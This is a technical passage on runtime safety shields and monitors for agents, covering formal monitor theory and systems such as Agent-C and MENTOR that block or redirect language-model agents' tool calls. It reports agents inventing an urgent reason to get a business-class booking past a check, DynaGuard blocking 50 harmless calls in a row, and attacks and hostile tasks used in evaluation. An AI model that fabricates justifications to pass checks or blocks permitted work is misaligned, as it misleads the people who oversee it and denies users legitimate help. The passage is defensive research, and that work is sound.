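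This guarantee covers one image at a time. If errors were independent, the chance that 100 successive sets all contained the true state would be $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. The risk of an unsafe action can be much lower than the risk of a missed state, because the allowed actions are often safe even when the set misses the true state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* builds an MDP of the shielded agent, including its perception errors, and uses a model checker to calculate the overall probability of staying safe. That probability still depends on a model of the environment and of the errors.

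The 95% guarantee also holds only if the images in operation resemble the calibration images. If an airport collects its 500 calibration images in summer, the guarantee does not cover the first day of snow. The same condition applies when a language model supplies the labels from text, which may come from someone trying to mislead the model.

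## What a shield needs from the set of actions

The shields described so far mostly choose among a small number of actions, such as two valve settings, four directions or 85 combinations of speed and turning rate. Alshiekh and colleagues define the action set as a finite list, and their synthesis algorithm goes through all of it for every game state and label. This is why people often say that shielding needs an enumerable action space, one small enough for a program to list. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, the main setback of shielding was that existing methods handled only true-or-false inputs and outputs.

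The claim mixes up five different ways in which a shield uses the actions:

1. For every game state and label, synthesis checks whether some action keeps the game in the winning region.
2. A preemptive shield describes all the safe actions to the agent.
3. A post-posed shield finds one safe action to replace an unsafe one.
4. The abstraction gives every action an effect, which is the set of labels that may follow it.
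5. Everything the agent does that could matter to the rule reaches the shield as one of these actions.

Listing the actions is the simplest way to check that a safe one exists, describe the safe ones and find a replacement for an unsafe one, but a formula can often be used instead. With either method, the effects of the actions must be known and the shield must cover every action the agent can take, because the proof of safety relies on both conditions at every step.

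### Eight headings and 10^470 strings

In the driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, the network chooses among eight headings. For each game state and label, the shield can use eight bits to record which headings are safe.

Now suppose that the action contains a text written by a language model, which builds text from a fixed vocabulary of word fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 100 tokens is

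$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

A computer that tested a trillion of them per second would need about $10^{450}$ years for a single game state.

A post-posed shield checks only the text the agent proposes, so it doesn't have to test every possible text. Suppose the text is an email address and the rule allows only addresses on an approved list. The shield reads at most 100 tokens and looks the address up, so the other $10^{470}$ possible texts don't affect its running time.

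A preemptive shield can also avoid the full list by treating each token as a separate choice. At every position, it removes the tokens after which the text could no longer become an approved address. This takes at most 100 × 50,000, or 5 million, tests for the whole text. Each test looks ahead, as the safety game does, to check whether the text can still be finished acceptably.

### Formulas in place of lists

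Describing actions by tests instead of listing them predates shielding. In Schneider's paper on security monitors, the automaton for "no sending after reading a file" has two states, and its transitions are labeled with tests such as "this step is not a send", so one test covers every possible message.

Rodríguez and colleagues apply this idea to the safety game. For their rule about the integers $x$ and $y$, described earlier, the shield checks a proposed $y$ with three comparisons ($x < 10$, $y > 9$ and $y \le x$) and one lookup in the winning region, even though there are infinitely many integers. The solver also determines during synthesis whether a safe action exists.

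A shield can be stricter than necessary if the designer simplifies the formulas. In the same rule, when $x$ is below 9, the system can also choose a $y$ that makes both $y > 9$ and $y \le x$ false. Synthesis runs faster if it ignores this option, and it still finds a shield whenever one exists. But if $x$ is 0 and the agent proposes 2, the faster shield replaces 2 with a number such as −1, even where the rule allows 2. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, designers usually give up the most permissive shield for efficiency.

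For motor commands, the safe actions often form a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its points. The barrier filter for the car near the cliff is an example. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the edge, it allows any acceleration from −5 to 0, and at 50 metres any from −5 to −2.5. Two endpoints describe infinitely many commands. A preemptive shield can pass the upper endpoint $u_{\max}$ to the agent, whose network outputs a number $z$ between 0 and 1, and the car then carries out

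$$u = -5 + (u_{\max} + 5)\,z$$

With $z = 0.4$, the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared in the first case and at 4 in the second. Nonconvex sets need more care. A car in front of a pillar may be able to steer past it on either side, but the average of the two commands leads into the pillar. A solver can handle this by searching each side separately.

Finding a replacement is harder for text than for numbers. The closest safe value is usually a sensible choice for an acceleration, and Rodríguez and colleagues can compute it for any type of data for which an engineer defines a distance. But if an agent tries to send a medical report to an unapproved address, the approved address with the most similar spelling may belong to a stranger. Sending the report there would satisfy the formula, but refusing to send it would be better.

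### Known effects and complete coverage

If the abstraction doesn't define an action's effect, the shield can't compute the next game state, so it can't determine whether the action is safe.

The effects of actions don't have to be listed one by one either. A single rule can cover every possible payment, for example "the balance falls by the amount paid". An abstraction can also group a huge number of actions into a few classes, each containing actions with the same effects, if a program can tell from the action which class it belongs to. This is easy for a payment, where the amount is a number in a known place, but much harder when the action is itself a program, because no algorithm can determine the behaviour of every program.

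A modeller who knows nothing about an action's effect has to record that any label may follow it. If the agent controlling the water tank gets a third, undocumented button, the next label might be "overflow", so the shield blocks the button in every state, which is safe. Sending the undocumented action to the abstraction's error state would be a serious mistake, because the game would enter the paradise state and the shield would allow the button everywhere.

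Coverage matters because the shield can block only the actions it receives. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, give the example of a program with direct access to a hardware device, where the monitor can't intercept what the program does to the device. If the tank's agent can also open a drain through a maintenance panel, the shield can't block that action. The open drain could also make the level fall by more than 1 litre per second, which is the limit assumed in the shield's list of safe valve settings.

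In computer security, a component with complete coverage is called a reference monitor, which the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* trace to Anderson in 1972. It gets control at every event relevant to the policy. Covering only relevant events makes the requirement achievable, since the monitor needn't check what the tank's agent writes to a log file that nothing else reads. But deciding which events are irrelevant is part of modelling their effects. If another program opens the drain whenever a certain word appears in the log, writing to the log is an action on the tank.

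### What a monitor can enforce

Even with every action known and covered, some rules remain out of reach. Schneider's proof that a monitor which can only halt a program enforces only safety properties has three steps:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks on its own. A ban on leaking a secret fails this test, because whether an output depends on the secret also depends on what the output would have been with a different secret.
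2. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor has to reject a run as soon as it breaks the rule, even if later steps could have repaired it.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. The first step resembles the obstacle in Heck and colleagues' proof about probabilistic shields.

Ligatti and colleagues asked how much a monitor gains from more powerful interventions. They compare four kinds of monitor, each of which can also halt the program:

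- A truncation automaton can do nothing else.
- A suppression automaton can drop individual actions.
- An insertion automaton can add actions.
- An edit automaton can drop and add actions.

A post-posed shield intervenes like an edit automaton, since it drops the proposed action and inserts a safe one.

Whether the extra powers help depends on how strictly the monitor must leave rule-abiding runs alone. Under the strict standard, it must pass on every action of such a run unchanged before it considers the next one. If the program can take any action at any time, all four monitors then enforce exactly the safety properties, so the extra powers add nothing. The reason is that a run may break the rule now but still be able to repair the damage later. The monitor has to change the run at once, because the program might stop there. But if the program would have repaired the damage, the monitor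 has changed a run that obeyed the rule.

Under the looser standard, the output only has to be equivalent to the original run. An edit automaton can then enforce any property of finite runs by holding actions back until the whole sequence obeys the rule, then releasing them together. In one example, customers must pay for any apples they take. When a customer takes three apples, the monitor holds that action back. If the customer then pays for three apples, the monitor releases both actions. Otherwise, it cancels the purchase with a warning.

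Holding actions back doesn't work for most reinforcement learning agents. A drone, for example, has to move before it can observe where the wind has taken it, so the shield can't save up twenty moves and judge them together. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict standard for systems where an action has to return a result before the program continues. This fits the earlier finding that shields which enforce progress have to discourage some harmless actions. In software, holding actions back is sometimes possible, for example when an agent prepares several database changes and a program commits them all at once.

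The strict result can also change if something restricts the program in advance. Ligatti and colleagues consider a system in which every program closes its open files before it exits. A monitor that can only halt programs may then let a program open a file, because the program is certain to close it later, even though a run that ended with the file still open would break the rule.

Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's setting by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The two players in the safety game already reflect this distinction.

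### When doing nothing is harmful

The simplest response to an unsafe proposal is to refuse it and ask the agent for another, which avoids searching the action set for a replacement. Ligatti and colleagues assume that an empty run obeys every rule, because a program that hasn't started can't have broken one. Their definitions therefore make refusal safe. The assumption doesn't hold for the water tank, which runs dry if nobody opens the valve.

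A shield can treat refusal as one more action, "wait", with its own effect in the abstraction. Refusing is safe if waiting keeps the game in the winning region until the next acceptable proposal arrives. Suppose the tank is at 50 litres, the valve is free to switch, and waiting leaves the valve as it is. If the valve is closed, the level may fall to 1 litre within 49 seconds, and the valve must then open. If it is open, the level may rise to 98 litres within 24 seconds, and the valve must then close. The shield can therefore refuse for a while, but it needs a deadline and an action of its own to take when the deadline passes.

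The shield must also allow for the time the agent takes to answer. The car heading for the cliff needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If its agent takes two seconds to propose a new action, the car travels another 60 metres. The shield must either start refusing unsafe actions 150 metres from the cliff or brake while it waits.

In software, the world often stands still between actions. A file that an agent may not delete is still there after the refusal, and nothing gets worse if the agent tries something else. Three situations are exceptions:

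- **An action is overdue.** A refused payment may miss its due date, and a refused alarm may leave people in a burning building.
- **The agent is halfway through a task.** Schneider gives the rule that a seller, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver. A monitor can enforce it by halting the seller, but the customer has then paid for nothing. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees delivery, isn't a safety property.
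- **Attempts are limited.** Schneider considers a rule that limits the number of steps a user may wait for a resource. Halting the program enforces this rule, because no more steps occur. Letting the program try again may break it, because each attempt can use up a step.

The second situation also explains a disagreement about definitions. Könighofer and colleagues count deadlines as safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues say that the rule "release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it" isn't purely a safety property, because they include runs that end early. Under their definition, a run that ends eight steps after the agent acquires a resource, with the resource still in use, has broken the rule, even though the agent could have released it in the next two steps. Their definition is more useful for an agent that a monitor may halt at any time, because it takes into account what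 the agent leaves unfinished.

Asking the agent to propose again also requires a reliable check. An exact check rejects every unsafe proposal, however many the agent makes. If the check wrongly accepts even a small fraction of them, the chance that one gets through grows with the number of attempts. Limiting the attempts reduces this risk, but the shield then needs a safe action to use when they run out.

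### Five kinds of action

The table applies the five needs to different kinds of action. A typed tool call is a request to run a named function whose arguments have fixed types, such as a number or a date. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Most of the difficulty with programs and messages is in knowing their effects. Refusing an action solves the other problems only where doing nothing is safe.

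| Kind of action | Does a safe action exist? | Describing all safe actions | Finding a replacement | Known effects | Complete coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite moves | Test each move | A list | Any safe move on the list | The designer writes them down for each move | Mostly a matter of wiring |
| Motor commands | Solve an inequality or call a solver | An interval or a formula | The nearest safe command | Equations of motion with bounds on the errors | Mostly a matter of wiring |
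| Typed tool calls | Yes, if refusing is safe; otherwise a solver can search the arguments | A formula over the arguments | A solver can find one, but refusing is often better | Need a model of each tool | Fails if an unchecked tool can do the same job |
| Programs | Yes, if running nothing is safe | No complete description in general | Run nothing, or a program already proved safe | No general method; a sandbox can limit them | Only at the boundary of the sandbox |
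| Messages to people | Yes, if silence is safe | A formula can cover the recipient but not the meaning | Silence or a prewritten text | Depend on the reader | Fails if the agent can reach people another way |

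## Shields for the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program sends the model the user's request, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model answers with ordinary text or a tool call, such as a request to read a certain order. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends everything to the model again, until the model ends the task.

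Tool calls are the closest match to the actions that a classical shield checks. The tool names form a short list. The arguments can take infinitely many values, but each has a declared type, so a formula can describe the allowed ones. A call is only text until the program runs the tool, so the shield can stop it before then. As with most software actions, refusing a call is usually harmless.

Two parts of the classical method, the formal rule and the data it is checked against, are harder to supply for language-model agents. A company's rules usually exist as a manual for employees, whereas the water tank's engineers could write their rule directly in LTL. Many of the facts a company's rules depend on, such as whether a trip is urgent, reach the agent as text rather than as a number from a sensor. Agent-C, a system from December 2025, leaves both problems mostly to engineers. MENTOR, from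 October 2026, uses language models for both.

### Identifying the customer before reading an order

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Agent-C on tau-bench in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. In this benchmark, an agent serves customers of an online shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. One shop rule requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else.

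In one test, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. Kamath and colleagues first tried an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent follows a written policy. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed the order's details without knowing who was asking.

In Agent-C, an engineer writes the rule in a small language with predicates such as "before", "after" and "for all". For identification by email, the rule allows a call that reads an order only if an earlier call looked up a user by email and three conditions hold:

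- The lookup returned a user and not an error.
- The order belongs to that user.
- The order exists.

The ownership condition blocks the tool call when a customer has identified themselves correctly but asks about someone else's order. The record of the run might not contain the name of the order's owner, so the tool's developer supplies a small function that reads it from the shop's database. The guarantee holds only if nothing else changes the database in the meantime.

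Agent-C translates the rule into a formula about the steps $t$ of a run. Leaving out the two simpler conditions, it is

$$\forall t\;\Big(\text{tool}_t = \text{read order}\;\rightarrow\;\exists\, t' < t\;\big(\text{tool}_{t'} = \text{find user}\;\wedge\;\text{output}_{t'} = \text{owner}(\text{order}_t)\big)\Big)$$

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace $\tau$. An SMT solver then checks whether the formulas for the trace and all the rules can be true together, meaning that some complete run starts with $\tau$ and obeys every rule. If the agent's first call reads the order, the lookup did not come before it and no later step can change that, so the solver finds no solution and Agent-C rejects the call. Agent-C accepts the same call after a lookup that returns Sofia Li's user ID.

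This test is weaker than solving a game, because the solver can assume any output for future calls. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every ticket it opens, and another allows closing only after a manager has approved. In a game against the environment, opening a ticket is a losing move, since the approval may never come. Agent-C allows it because there is a possible run in which the manager approves. For rules that only concern earlier steps, like the identification rule, the two tests give the same result.

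### Generating another call

Agent-C doesn't replace a rejected call itself. It makes the model generate a new one, in one of two ways.

If the model's weights are public, the program that runs the model can control generation token by token. It generates the tool's name and then one argument at a time, and if an argument has the wrong type, it discards only that argument. Once the call is complete, it queries the solver. If the call violates a constraint, the program goes back to before the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty against repeating the same violation.

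Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so for their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again and waits for another complete call. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that works with either method, completed 42.1% of the ordinary shop tasks when Agent-C backtracked in the text and 36.5% when it sent the prompt again. Backtracking also used about 40% fewer output tokens.

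If several attempts fail, Agent-C inserts a dummy call that only adds an error message to the record, so the model has an explanation next time. Agent-C also rejects a call if the solver runs out of time. Both choices are sound only where doing nothing is safe.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, and that any run that ends normally obeys all the rules. If the model stops before completing a required action, such as closing a ticket, Agent-C ends the run with an error mark. The second result doesn't cover such runs.

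### What 100% conformance counts

The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 hostile tasks to each group, in which the customer tries to do something the policy forbids, such as cancel another person's order. "Conformance" in the table is the share of runs that broke no rule. "Completed" is the share that also finished the task, measured only on the ordinary tasks. Each cell gives the result without Agent-C and then with it.

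| Model | Tasks | Conformance | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hostile, shop | 23.5% → 100% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hostile, airline | 47.1% → 100% | |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | Hostile, shop | 70.6% → 100% | |
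| GPT-5 | Hostile, airline | 78.4% → 100% | |

The paper's main result is that conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These figures match an average over all 199 tasks, including the hostile ones. On the 165 ordinary tasks alone, both models obeyed the rules about 86% of the time without a shield.

The headline task completion rate rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting the table's results by the number of tasks gives lower rates, which rise from about 66% to 69% and from about 61% to 64%. The gain is 3 to 5 percentage points either way.

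Weaker models gained more from Agent-C. Qwen3-32B's completion rate on the shop tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3% with Agent-C, compared with 37.4% with AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces hand-written rules. On the airline tasks, the model did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Ordinary tasks took Qwen3-32B an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

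The theorem predicts a perfect score, since the measure covers the policies that Kamath and colleagues encoded in the shield. The measure tests their software more than their rules. An agent that refuses every request would also score perfectly.

Some rules also depend on facts that the shield can't check. The policy requires the customer's explicit consent before certain changes, but tau-bench has no tool that records consent. Kamath and colleagues added one that only records the customer's approval in the trace. The shield can check that this entry comes before the change, but not that the customer actually consented.

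### Turning a travel manual into a game

A shield that only blocks actions can leave an agent stuck. The shield in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also suggests what to do next. It uses the same strategy templates as the progress-enforcing shields for the warehouse robot described earlier, which three of MENTOR's four authors also worked on.

Their running example is a company's manual for business trips. It has three rules:

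1. Check the distance before booking anything.
2. Don't book a flight if the distance is below 500 km.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. MENTOR's rules about the order of calls are LTL formulas for a trip from $x$ to $y$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& \neg\,\text{book}(x,y)\;\;W\;\;\text{checked}(x,y)\\
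& G\big(\text{short}(x,y) \rightarrow G\,\neg\,\text{book flight}(x,y)\big)\\
& F\,\text{booked}(x,y)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $W$ is weak "until", which doesn't require the distance check to ever happen. The last formula requires the agent to make a booking that succeeds. Without it, an agent that checked the distance and then stopped would have obeyed the manual.

A duty to eventually make a booking is a liveness property when a task has no end, so no finite trace can violate it. But an agent's task does end, and MENTOR treats the ending as a tool call named "done". "Eventually" then means "before done", so the shield can enforce the duty by refusing "done" until the booking has succeeded.

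The formulas apply to each route separately. A distance check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and a short distance on one route doesn't rule out flights on others.

MENTOR turns the formulas into a game in which the agent picks a tool and the environment picks the tool's output. For each position in the game, the template marks the unsafe calls and the calls that make progress on an open duty. For the trip, the formulas give:

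| Position | Unsafe calls | Calls that make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | Book a train, book a flight, done | Check the distance |
| Distance below 500 km | Book a flight, done | Book a train |
| Distance of 500 km or more | Done | Book a train, book a flight |
| Booking confirmed | None | Done |

The shield still allows calls that are neither unsafe nor useful, such as checking the distance again, so the agent can choose its own order wherever the manual doesn't specify one.

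The game covers only the names of the tools. The rule about business class concerns an argument, so MENTOR checks it separately with an SMT solver, as the constraint

$$\text{class} = \text{business} \;\rightarrow\; \text{urgent reason} \wedge \text{no economy seat}$$

The agent first tries to book a train and then a flight. MENTOR blocks both calls and suggests checking the distance. The agent checks it and gets 700 km. It then proposes a business-class flight, which is acceptable in the game but breaks the constraint on the class. MENTOR blocks the call, and the solver looks for arguments that satisfy all the constraints while keeping the route. MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. The agent books it, the booking succeeds, and "done" becomes available.

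### Facts that arrive as text

The solver needs as input whether there is an urgent reason, which has to be read from the employee's request. MENTOR does this with a labeler, a second language model that turns text into structured data. Before the agent's first call, the labeler converts the request into a record with the origin, the destination, the requested class and the entry "urgent: false". During the run, it also reads text outputs from tools and assigns each one a label from a short list, such as "500 km or more". All steps after the labeling are deterministic.

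Agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected business class. With MENTOR, an invented reason has no effect, because the entry for urgency is fixed in advance and the constraint refers to what the employee asked for.

A shield that lacks such advice can prevent the wrong booking and still leave the task unfinished. In 20 runs of a similar task, AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking 13 times, but 5 runs ended without any flight booked. DynaGuard did worse on another flight task. It blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it wrongly applied a rule that the agent must ask for confirmation.

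### Advice in the prompt and changes to the tokens

MENTOR has two ways of acting on the agent, one of which is the prompt shield, which writes text into the record. If the shield blocks a call, it gives the agent the sentence of the manual that the call would violate and suggests a call with complete arguments. If it allows a call while a duty is unmet, it adds a reminder of the duty to the tool's output.

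This works only if the model follows the advice, and small models often don't. In one test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had to treat a patient with low magnesium, and the manual required it to check the food stock before handing out food. It tried to give milk without checking. The prompt shield blocked the call and suggested checking the stock, but the model repeated the blocked call and tried other calls until the run ended, and the patient was never treated.

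The token shield adapts the reweighting used for the warehouse robot and changes the probabilities while the model writes a call. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of the next token $\tau$. The new weight is

$$
w(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ leads only to unsafe calls,}\\ p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ continues a call that makes progress,}\\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}
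$$

and the program rescales the weights to add up to 1. The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and grows with every step on which the agent doesn't make the useful call. Anand and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5. If the shield removes no token, this raises a useful call from a probability of 10% to 40% at the first step.

Tool names can start with the same token. Before the distance check, every name that starts with "book" is unsafe, so the shield can remove the token "book". If the check then returns 300 km, booking a train is safe but booking a flight isn't, so the shield has to leave "book" available and remove only the next token that leads to "flight".

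In the test with the patient, the token shield kept Llama from writing the call that gives food. The model checked the stock, found cheese and treated the patient successfully.

The token shield can't guarantee compliance on its own, because it restricts each argument separately, and values that are safe individually can be unsafe together. MENTOR therefore also checks every finished call. The token shield needs access to the model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. Engineers also have to adapt it to each model's format for tool calls.

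### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on MANTRA, a benchmark from the same team. Two of the four domains they used come from a successor of tau-bench. They ran each task five times. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all five runs succeeded, first without a shield and then with the prompt shield.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
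| Operations | 47 | 62 → 77 | 64 → 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (patients) | 43 | 49 → 63 | 58 → 72 |
| Retail | 57 | 21 → 40 | 23 → 26 |
| Airline | 44 | 34 → 61 | 55 → 64 |

All eight scores rose, but their standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The largest gains came on another benchmark, AgentOrca, with weak models. With the prompt shield, the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 completed in all five runs rose from 0% to 76% in banking and from 0% to 85% in healthcare.

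MENTOR usually beat the other guards in these tests. However, with Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four open models, AgentSpec succeeded in 84% of single runs in the operations domain, compared with 79% for MENTOR's prompt shield. The AgentSpec rules were produced with MENTOR's method for translating manuals, so AgentSpec shared part of that method's benefit.

### Why the two systems' scores differ

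Agent-C's 100% and MENTOR's 40% on retail tasks measure different things. Agent-C's conformance counts runs without a violation, whether or not the agent finished the task. MENTOR's score requires the agent to finish the task and obey the manual in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score only 59% ($0.9^5$) on MENTOR's measure.

The measure in the Agent-C paper closest to MENTOR's results is the share of tasks completed. In that paper, GPT-5 completed 73.6% of the shop tasks and 42.8% of the airline tasks. In single runs, GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR completed 53% of the retail tasks and 65% of the airline tasks. The models, tasks and checks all differ, so these numbers can't show which shield is better.

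Anand and colleagues scored runs with the benchmark's own evaluator, which is separate from the rules in their shield, so the score can fall if MENTOR's version of a rule is wrong. Agent-C's conformance covers the policies its engineers had encoded, so it would be less likely to reveal such a mistake.

Chance explains only part of MENTOR's failures. With the shield, GPT-5.4 mini failed all five runs on 37% of the retail tasks. Some of these tasks may be too hard for the model. But on the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the model solved 95% at least once in five runs without the shield and 86% with it. This difference of about four tasks could be noise, but it would also be consistent with the shield sometimes blocking a correct solution.

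A shield like MENTOR can block correct solutions or allow wrong ones for two reasons:

**Wrong rules.** MENTOR uses three instances of a language model to translate a manual. One writes the formulas, one writes example runs and marks each as compliant or not, and one settles disagreements between them. A program checks the formulas against the marked runs and sends any conflicts back. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the translation is correct. If the instances misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the check does not detect the error.

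An agent's success depends on which model writes the rules. The main results use rules written by Claude Opus 5. For the operations manual, the agent Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of the tasks with those rules, 68% with rules from GPT-5.5, and 34% with rules from either a Claude Sonnet model or Qwen3.8. For the retail manual, each of the three agents did best with rules from a different model.

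**Wrong labels.** A shield can apply its formulas correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the labeler mislabels an output. If the labeler labels 700 km as "below 500 km", the shield blocks every flight on that route for the rest of the run. If it labels 300 km as "500 km or more", the shield permits a flight that the manual forbids.

Anand and colleagues swapped only the labeler. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three attempts.

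| Labeler | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68 | 44 |
| Five open models without such training | 2 to 7 | 35 to 44 |

Without a shield, Qwen3 succeeded five times out of five on 33% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. A shield with a poor labeler was therefore much worse than no shield. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference, probably because fewer of the facts there arrive as text. Good labels cost little, at most about 1.2 cents per task with GPT-4.1, the most expensive labeler.

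On MANTRA, MENTOR also stops blocking "done" after 25 calls, even if a duty is still open, and the run ends after 40 calls in any case. Without such limits, an agent that kept failing to fulfil a duty could run forever.

The evaluator can also be wrong. Anand and colleagues left a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scoring program doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake domain, the agent has to look up a patient's insurance and other details and pass the results to a registration tool. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the program counted as successes, the agent had registered the patient with values that didn't match the lookups.

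### Who writes the rules

Engineers wrote Agent-C's rules by hand, and Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set from the policy text. With Qwen3-8B on the ordinary shop tasks, both sets gave 100% conformance and 42.1% task completion, although the generated set contained some unnecessary checks. This test covered one agent in one domain, and its result is hard to reconcile with MENTOR's, where the choice of rule-writing model could halve the score. The shop's policy may be easier to translate into rules.

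Each rule in AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, has a trigger, conditions and an action to take if the conditions fail. In Progent, by Shi and colleagues, a language model writes limits on each tool's arguments for the task at hand. Progent checks each call without the history of the run. In the flight example, its rules required only that the class be economy, business or first, so calls with invented urgent reasons passed. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) write policies in Datalog, a logic programming language. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that these policies can require an earlier event but not a later one.

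Similar guards can constrain robots that follow a language model's plans. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang et al., 2024) translates LTL rules into a filter that removes a robot's unsafe actions.

| System | Who writes the rules | What it checks | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard | Nobody formalises them | A language model judges each call against the policy text | Blocks and explains |
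| Progent | A language model, for each task | Arguments of the current call | Blocks |
| AgentSpec | Engineers, or a language model given examples | The current call and, if a rule uses them, earlier ones | The action named in the rule |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Engineers | The current call and earlier events | Blocks |
| Agent-C | Engineers | Order of calls, arguments, database | Makes the model generate another call |
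| Contracts (Xiao and colleagues) | A language model, with human review | Order, arguments, totals, open duties | Blocks and explains, redirects or asks a person |
| MENTOR | Language models | Order, arguments, open duties | Blocks and suggests a call |

The contracts that Xiao and colleagues introduced in September 2026 split each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, the monitor can report whether the service or the agent was at fault. The shields described earlier allow every action once the environment breaks the model. These contracts address that weakness by making a broken assumption a reason to block.

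A language model drafts the contracts, but it can only combine tests from a fixed list, such as "this tool ran", "this argument matches a pattern" or "this total is at most N". A program then translates each formula back into English so that a person can review it.

Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts with a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on seven customer-service domains, including the banking and healthcare tasks on which MENTOR helped Llama. The policy permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others.

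| Setting | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

Both methods that relied on a language model to apply the policy also blocked many legitimate requests. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the policy in the prompt prevented only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the contracts still prevented 98%. The share of permitted tasks that the agent completed with contracts fell to 68%, because the shield can't make the agent more capable. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and the implementation builds on that company's software.

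When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 23 models, missing rules were a larger problem than wrong labels. The contracts caught 75.1% of the unsafe runs, and giving the monitor the true value of its most important label raised this to only 75.4%. The remaining unsafe runs broke rules that weren't in the library.

### Rules about approval need a record of approval

Most of the rules in this section require an earlier event, such as an identity check, a distance check or a manager's approval, before a risky call. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well generic rules of this form work without being adapted to an application. In October 2026 they replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can also refer to data and elapsed time. No agent ran during the replay, so the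 study measures only which runs the rules would have flagged.

One set of five rules covers destroying data, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices, with one rule for each. Every rule requires approval at some earlier step. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in one collection and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in another, AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, which is far too many for a shield that blocks automatically.

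The data caused this, not the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user writes only one message, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action, as a keyword list would have. In tau-bench, where customers reply to the agent, 52.5% of the runs include permission before the first database change.

Sorting the tools into the five classes was another source of error. Kekatos and colleagues sorted them by keywords in their names, and the results fully matched their classification by hand for 47 of 54 names. Their approval keyword "ack" also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools until they corrected the list.

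Rules about specific data did better. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule about approval with one that flags only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in the account data. This reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79% to 70%.

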